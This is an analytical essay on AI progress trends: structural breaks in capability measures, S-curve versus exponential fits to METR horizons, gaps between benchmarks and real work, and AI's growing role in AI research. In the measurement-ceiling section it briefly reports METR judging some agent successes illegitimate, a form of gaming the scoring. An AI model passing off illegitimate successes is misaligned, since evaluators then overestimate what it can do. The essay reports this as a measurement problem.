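A more recent break may also have come in a narrower skill, designing experiments and learning from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on this skill with eight machine-learning tasks. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, codes and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

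The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed for a given score / computing time the model needed for the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long the expert and the model took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert ends with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reached that score in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model ends with the lower score after 40 hours and the expert reached it in 10, the multiplier is 0.25. This method can't distinguish between very weak models, because they all end up below the expert's first result, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare old models with GPT-4 and then convert the result.

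GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, GPT-5.2 had 0.28, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Jaffe and Sherburn scanned the results of 17 leading models for a break in the trend. The F statistic for a break peaked at 26.5 on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and fewer than one in a thousand simulated series without a break peaked that high. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The date of the break is less certain. When they resampled the tasks and attempts, the break fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the samples and on a nearby release in most of the others.

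A second measure from the same attempts shows no clear break. The performance multiplier compares a model's final score with the expert's, however long each took. Its F also peaked on December 11, at 7.2, but simulated series without a break reached that value 12% of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for it, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Searching for the date makes a high F more likely by chance. If the date had been fixed in advance, random errors would have produced an F that high from 17 models less than 1% of the time. Comparing the two fits by BIC would also have favored a break, by about 4 points, even with a penalty for the unknown date.

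The two measures can differ because scores usually rise quickly at the start of an attempt and slowly towards the end. A model that finishes slightly above the expert may therefore have passed the expert's final score much earlier.

| | Rise in compute multiplier | Rise in performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 | 9-fold (0.03 to 0.28) | 3.2-fold (0.22 to 0.70) |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 8-fold (0.28 to 2.30) | 1.6-fold (0.70 to 1.14) |

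After GPT-5.2, the final score improved much less than before, but the compute multiplier rose nearly as much. Some of the break in the trend may therefore come from scores flattening within each attempt, rather than from models improving faster at designing experiments.

The break was still there when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of time. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2, and with every 4.6 points from then on. If all abilities had sped up together, this relationship would have stayed the same, so a general speed-up doesn't explain the break either.

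### An S-curve in METR's data

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that growth was about to slow down. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast the curve rises and when it reaches its inflection point. The best fit put that point at June 6, 2025, so the monthly gains in hours should already have been shrinking for eight months. METR had tried the same kind of curve earlier and found an inflection point far in the future.

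Much of this result depends on the scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the raw time. Consider a curve that is 10% too high for a model with a three-hour horizon and 50% too low for a model with a four-minute horizon:

| | Three-hour model, 10% too high | Four-minute model, 50% too low |
|---|---|---|
| Error in minutes | 18 | 2 |
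| Squared error in minutes | 324 | 4 |
| Error in doublings | 0.14 | 1 |
| Squared error in doublings | 0.02 | 1 |

In a fit to raw time, the newer model's small relative error counts 81 times as much as the older model's large one, while on a logarithmic scale the older model's error counts about 50 times as much. The raw-time fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and barely uses the first five years of data. The logarithmic scale seems better suited to these measurements because their errors are roughly proportional to the length of the horizon. METR says its intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so an error of an hour is ordinary for a three-hour horizon but impossible for a four-minute one.

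The S-curve's mean squared error in raw time was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise that error and METR did not.

They also proposed a model with a mechanism behind it:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base ability of language models and the contribution from reasoning each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning contribution applies only to reasoning models. The fit put the inflection points at November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. In this account, the gains from larger models and more data were already fading when reasoning arrived, and total ability kept growing only because reasoning was improving quickly. Without another breakthrough of similar size, progress would level off.

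Ge and colleagues were cautious about their results. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and their second model had more parameters than METR's line. They called continued exponential growth plausible and aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. A later version for a machine-learning conference, *Position*, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

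### The models that came next

Critics of the paper replied quickly. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the paper appeared, and says these models effectively refuted it. Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in a list of wrongly predicted plateaus, ahead of the solar forecasts, with a chart showing the next model far from the fitted curve.

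This objection is strong against the simple S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record in August 2025 was about three hours, so the curve must have been below that at its inflection point in June, which means its ceiling was below about six hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as high, and only the very bottom of its interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, is compatible with such a ceiling.

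The second model is harder to refute. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens, so no AI model released in February could have shown which was right. Later measurements are needed, but the best AI models' time horizons are now too long for METR's older tasks to measure well. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have this limit. Its record of 174 in November 2026 was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which counts against a plateau beginning in the summer, although the index measures something broader than the time horizon.

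The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that growth is exponential, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling would also have fitted the new models' results.

### Why early data can't settle it

Every S-curve of this kind has a matching exponential that it follows closely at first. If K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, the two curves are

S-curve: y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

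exponential: y = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

Dividing the second by the first gives 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)), which equals 1/(1 − y/K), where y is the height of the S-curve. The gap between them therefore depends only on how close the S-curve is to its ceiling:

| Height of the S-curve, as a share of its ceiling | How far the exponential is above it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (the inflection point) | a factor of 2 |
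| 90% | a factor of 10 |

A difference of 11% is far too small for METR to detect. Even the factor of two at the inflection point is within METR's uncertainty for Opus 4.6, which has a central estimate of 12 hours and an interval that extends down to 5.3 hours. Using many models helps because random errors partly cancel out. Errors that affect all models equally aren't a problem either, because they shift the whole line without bending it. But the errors that matter most here affect the newest models most, and those models are mainly where an S-curve differs from an exponential.

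Exponential and S-curve forecasts diverge long before the data show which curve is right. With a doubling time of four months, an S-curve at a tenth of its ceiling takes about 13 months to reach its inflection point. A forecaster at the start of that period would see almost perfect exponential growth and might predict a 64-fold increase over two years, but the ceiling allows at most tenfold.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows the same problem with METR's own results. It fits four curves for ability over time to the task data. One is a straight line, which means the time horizon grows exponentially, two steepen, and one levels off towards a ceiling. All four fit the existing data about equally well. The straight line predicts a one-month time horizon in September 2028, and the steepening curves predict it in November 2027 and January 2028. The curve with a ceiling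 almost never reaches one month.

In the discussion of that analysis, a METR researcher objected that it had left out the models from 2019 to 2023, which some of the curves would fit poorly. When the author added them, the four curves still fit about equally well overall, but all of them fit poorly around a visible kink where the growth rate changed. The earlier data helps to show that the trend changed in the past, but it gives very little information about a ceiling because it comes from the lower part of any S-curve.

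### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues explain the long exponential trend as a series of S-curves multiplied together. They prove a theorem about a simplified case in which k technologies start growing at the same time but level off one after another. Their product first grows as e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate falls by one each time a technology levels off, so with three technologies it drops from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. On a logarithmic chart this would look like a gradual slowdown. METR's data show a speed-up in 2024. Explaining that requires a technology that starts late, as reasoning does in the model Ge and colleagues fitted.

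Total ability can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving, even if each one's gains eventually level off. Suppose a new technology arrives every year, and each eventually multiplies ability by eight, which is three doublings. The doublings follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, and it takes about 18 months to go from 10% to 90% of them. Because each technology speeds up while the previous one slows down, total ability doubles about every four months, and the growth rate stays within 4% of its average. No existing benchmark could detect such small variations. The airspeed record also depended on one technology taking over from another, as jets replaced propellers, but its steps were large enough to see.

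Now suppose no new technologies arrive. When the last one has delivered half of its doublings, growth is still at about 90% of its usual rate, but a year later it is at about 14%. An analyst with perfect data on ability would have had almost no warning, because the slowdown happens when nobody makes the next invention. To foresee it, the analyst would have had to look at what researchers were working on. Ge and colleagues likewise leave the question of the next breakthrough to people who know the field.

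## Do trends on AI tests hold for real work?

A forecaster can fit the right curve to benchmark scores and still be wrong about ordinary work. A forecast about work depends both on how the scores change over time and on how they relate to what people can get done with a model. Tests for a structural break examine only how the scores change over time.

Suppose a model can handle test tasks eight times as long as the real tasks it can handle. If that ratio stays the same, the test still gives the right growth rate for real work, but real work lags by three doublings, which is a year if the doubling time is four months. If the ratio grows, the test also overstates the growth rate for real work.

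### What the tests leave out

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a computer can score, so the tasks involve little judgement. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes other differences from real work that METR itself had listed. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, and few require careful use of limited resources or penalise mistakes. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields.

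Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace office workers. METR's original paper gives some reason to think we can learn more. AI agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, but their success on both rose at a similar rate, which is consistent with a constant gap. However, even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

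To see what automatic scoring misses, METR (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests about 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Maintainers also rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

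Tasks that are easy to score also suit reinforcement learning, so developers can improve their models fastest on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's guess that agents do better on MirrorCode, a newer coding benchmark, than on METR's own suite because MirrorCode's tasks have precise, checkable specifications, because companies already train on similar tasks, or both. Goodhart's law can apply here without anyone cheating, since the models really do improve at such tasks but may improve less at everything else.

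Before Google released Gemini 4, people with direct access told Bloomberg that it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it for work. Google disputed this, and Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* also quotes an employee who denied that it struggled with messy coding tasks. The people with access and the employee are all anonymous, so their accounts are weak evidence either way.

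### The measurement ceiling

By January, the latest models failed few of METR's tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". METR did not consider its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

When so few hard tasks remain, small scoring decisions have large effects. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a May risk report in which METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. If a model seems to complete 60% of such tasks and 16% of those successes don't count, its true success rate is about 50%. In the same report, METR put the best public models' horizons at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. On a curve with that shape, lowering the success rate from 60% to 50% cuts the estimated 50% horizon almost in half.

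The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the suite is far from saturated if METR requires 80% or 95% success. He also thinks 50% is too low a bar, since the main problem with these models is reliability. But very high success rates are hard to measure. If faulty scoring rejects correct answers on 2% of the tasks, no model can reach 99% without cheating.

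How much progress a new model shows can also depend on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR has found that the two horizons grow at similar rates over longer periods.

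### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasts from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does for researchers. Using data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their staff give to AI agents, he estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

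For comparison, Naam estimated what METR's tests would show for the same models. Among the models METR had measured, every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon, and he extended this rule to newer models. The resulting horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its internal figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its internal figure. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

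Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that this might account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. Since METR's tasks are also cleaner, gaps of that size aren't surprising.

Naam's claim about growth is more serious, because a widening gap can't be treated as a fixed delay. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts from METR's chart or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report he relied on, gives enough numbers for a rough check. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's estimates. The others come from drawing METR's success curve through those estimates, using task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range's endpoints.

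| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% horizon grew by about 30% in seven months, which is equivalent to doubling every 19 months. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim at 80% success, but at 50% success, progress on real work nearly kept up with the benchmark.

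The difference arises because the curve became flatter. In March, success fell steeply as tasks got longer. By October, agents did much better on long tasks but had not improved as much on short ones. However, the 80% figures are uncertain, because 16 minutes is far below the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had completed 32% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam's own estimate should be steadier, because OpenAI's charts cover several task lengths.

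Naam also adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Such adjustments greatly affect the 80% horizon, because if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could succeed on 80% of them, however short they were. In the rough calculation above, treating 10% of tasks as impossible raises October's 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 26, and treating 20% that way raises it to 44.

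Even 44 minutes is only a twelfth of the nine hours that Naam derived from the benchmark. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference in how people's times are counted would then leave almost no gap. Both assumptions favor the benchmark, but they show that the factor of 33 alone is weak evidence of how far tests exaggerate ability.

In its November 2026 evaluations, METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially. Naam accepts the trend on benchmarks but doubts what it implies for work inside companies, so this finding doesn't refute that view.

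### Which tasks do researchers hand over?

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may choose differently as models improve. This could change the results considerably, because success rates vary widely between kinds of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

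If researchers gave a model equal numbers of monitoring tasks and difficult coding tasks, its overall success rate would be 52%. The rate would rise to 63% if monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks and fall to 41% if it shrank to 30%, even though the model hadn't changed.

OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned what agents do well and delegated more of that work, which would make progress look faster than it was. But they may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, which would hide progress. OpenAI's earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes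 only part of this effect, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

The measurements have other weaknesses. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The times for humans to complete the tasks were estimates, as they are for many of METR's longest tasks. A human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

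METR has tried to combine real research with a fixed task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, but called this estimate very uncertain.

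Six AI models then started from an already highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while people would have cut it by about 4% for the same money. Computers can measure training time very precisely, so these small gains show that a task can be easy to check and still hard for AI. Newer models did better than older ones, but results from a single project can't establish a trend.

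### From more code to more software

The cost of checking an agent's work largely determines whether a success rate below 80% is useful. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, an agent succeeds with probability p, and someone needs c minutes to check the result. If the person has to do the task from scratch whenever the agent fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − p) × T

Delegation saves time on average if the checking time, c, is less than p × T, the agent's chance of success multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task alone. For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, that limit is about 83 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, the expected time falls from three hours to just under two. If checking takes two hours, delegating takes longer on average than doing the task alone.

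Checking the AI's output seems to have taken a lot of time in METR's randomised trial of early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. Afterwards, they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are poor evidence about real output.

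METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from late 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. These estimates probably understate the time saved. Many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR decided to redesign the experiment because comparing work done with and without AI gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

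Across a larger set of developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match.

Such a difference is possible even if the extra code is good. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves everything else unchanged, a team whose members spend a share s of their time on coding can produce

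1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

times as many releases. For s = 0.36 this comes to 1.3, or 30% more. Developers also have to decide what to build, review code, test it and talk to users, so a share of about a third is believable. Some of the extra code may also be worthless, and these totals can't distinguish the two explanations. The flat downloads suggest that even the number of releases may overstate what users gained.

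### Capability and economic change

Richard Hanania thinks people in AI were right that it would improve very fast, which makes it more puzzling to him that the growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life they also predicted have not followed. OpenAI similarly conceded in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation like a person, "not much about the world changed".

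Some economic forecasts were too high, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low in both 2025 and 2026. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic reached by July 2026 is only about a thousandth of the world economy, so their revenue can grow far faster than expected without much effect on total economic growth.

A common reply is that companies take time to adopt a new technology. After Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's range, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argued that a new record won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. If slow adoption is the whole explanation, people who already use AI heavily should be getting the results you would expect from the benchmarks.

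OpenAI's researchers are probably as close to that condition as anyone. In October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which slow adoption can't explain. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that seemed finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

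However, the same researchers find the agents extremely valuable. In one internal survey, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In another, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers are opinions, and METR's trial showed how wrong such opinions can be. But researchers who can quickly recognise a failed result lose little when an agent fails. A company that used agents for payroll or medical records might discover a mistake only after it had done damage, so such companies have good reason to wait for more reliable agents.

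## Has AI's own share in AI research broken the old trend?

AI companies build the agents that their own researchers use, so a better agent helps to build the next one. Most earlier trends had no such loop; a faster aeroplane, for example, didn't help engineers design the next one. If AI agents have become one of the main drivers of AI progress, the conditions behind the old trend have changed, and we can't predict what comes next by extending a line fitted to years when people did nearly all the research.

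There are signs that AI can do part of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could rerun about 20% of the published studies in a test called CORE-Bench in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

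Chip designers have used computers to design chips for decades, so some feedback is normal. Its effect on the trend depends on its strength. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that this need not happen, because improvements may also get harder to find.

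### When does feedback speed growth up?

Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to reach the same ability. If the number of researchers and computers stays fixed, the simplest version of their model is

improvement per year = c × A^ε

where c is a constant and ε is roughly how many per cent faster improvements come when A is 1% higher. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(ε − 1). The table gives the growth rate after A has risen tenfold:

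| ε | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 63% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 158% |

Exponential growth with fixed inputs requires ε to be exactly 1. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries kept growing steadily only by putting more and more effort into research.

AI adds a second term to ε:

ε = effect of past progress on research + (effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability)

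Suppose the first term is 0.4 and AI's term rises from 0 to 0.3. Research now goes faster, but ε is only 0.7, so growth will still fade unless the company keeps adding staff or computers. For growth to speed up without these additions, AI's term would have to exceed 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI can therefore speed up progress a lot without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

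### When computing power runs short

In the basic model, ability depends on A × T, where T is the computing power used for training, so better algorithms can fully replace more computers. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

ability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more computers. The truth is probably between the two formulas. One cited estimate is that pre-training algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones, which suggests that some improvements help only at large scale.

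Experiments also need computers. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and other work besides the final training runs. If AI agents propose ten times as many ideas and the company can test only as many as before, most ideas have to wait. Researchers have tried to estimate how well extra labour can make up for missing experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

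AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of resources, and AI improves only the second. Halving what the second process uses cuts the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again cuts the total to 62.5. Even if the second process used none, the total would be 50, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. Someone who measured only the early part would see feedback that seemed strong enough to last.

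A company with better models can ease these limits by earning more revenue and buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to work more slowly than the one through algorithms.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Growth sustains itself if

return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

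They put the first factor at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. The third factor is about 6.5, the number of points the index gains when A rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The second factor must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, one extra point on the index brings 15% more research effort. That makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point.

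In early 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not clearly found any productivity gain. This implies that productivity rose about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. One extra point would then lead to another 0.56, then 0.32, and so on, until the feedback died out at a total of about 2.3 points.

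They concluded in September that AI progress was probably not yet sustaining itself. They also thought the fourfold figure was too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may be worth much more than the first ones.

The 15% threshold is itself uncertain, because the return to research depends on two growth rates that nobody outside the companies can measure well:

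| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain in effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 23% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |

Research effort may well have grown more than threefold lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The tenfold figure in the last row is the highest published estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, and if it is right, even 9% per point is enough. But the index has risen more slowly than that figure implies. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms that improved tenfold a year should have raised the index by about 25 points a year, and algorithms that improved threefold by about 17. Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since September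 2024.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on staff and computing power. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR published its findings on November 5.

Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That baseline already includes most of the faster period that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models,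 so this would be a second speed-up.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI but called that figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and made few important contributions on its own.

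Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report, which ran to about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

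METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. It also criticised its host, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

### How productive are the researchers?

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

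Earlier polls had drawn similar criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. METR (2026) found in May that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged, not from opinions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model he tried. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and he noted that some colleagues disagreed with him.

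Even large gains in productivity may have a modest effect on the overall pace. With algorithms improving threefold a year and training compute growing 4.5-fold, their product, A × T, grows 13.5-fold a year. Ability on the index follows the logarithm of this product, so doubling the pace would require A × T to grow by 13.5², or about 180-fold, a year. If compute still grows 4.5-fold, algorithms must improve about 40-fold a year instead of threefold.

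According to the German version of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR's staff had thought a marked speed-up unlikely for much the same reason: progress depends heavily on growing compute, and research has diminishing returns.

Researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing some earlier AI models. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, an input's share of spending also measures how strongly research effort responds to it, so a 12-fold increase in productivity would multiply research effort by 12^(1/3), or 2.3. If algorithms then improve 2.3 times as fast, the overall pace by this rough calculation is only 1.5 times the old one, at the bottom of METR's interval. Labour may count for more than a third, the index may exaggerate the speed-up, or other inputs may have grown too, including the money companies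 spend on running agents. A speed-up from such spending lasts only as long as the spending keeps growing.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

Five days after METR's report, the *AI 2027* group revised its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This agrees with METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. By the update's estimate, a speed-up of this size came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario, which had predicted faster progress for 2025 than actually occurred.

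Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. He had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group defines this as AI so capable that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now expect to see this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

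They supported the new date with several extrapolations, most of them very simple:

| What they extended | Main assumption | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | It keeps improving in a straight line at the recent faster rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them | The reports are accurate and the gain grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
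| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The recent shift towards automation continues | Late 2027 |
| How much each index point adds to AI's help with research | This amount keeps growing in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software alone can produce runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | The model is right, and only its settings were off | February 2027 (median) |

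The fourth row has two dates because the answer depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. The date is December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help then and the whole speed-up has happened since.

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods share data. Most start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic reported about its own staff and tasks, so one error could shift several dates together. The methods also extend new trends, which have only a year of history if AI's contribution was negligible a year ago.

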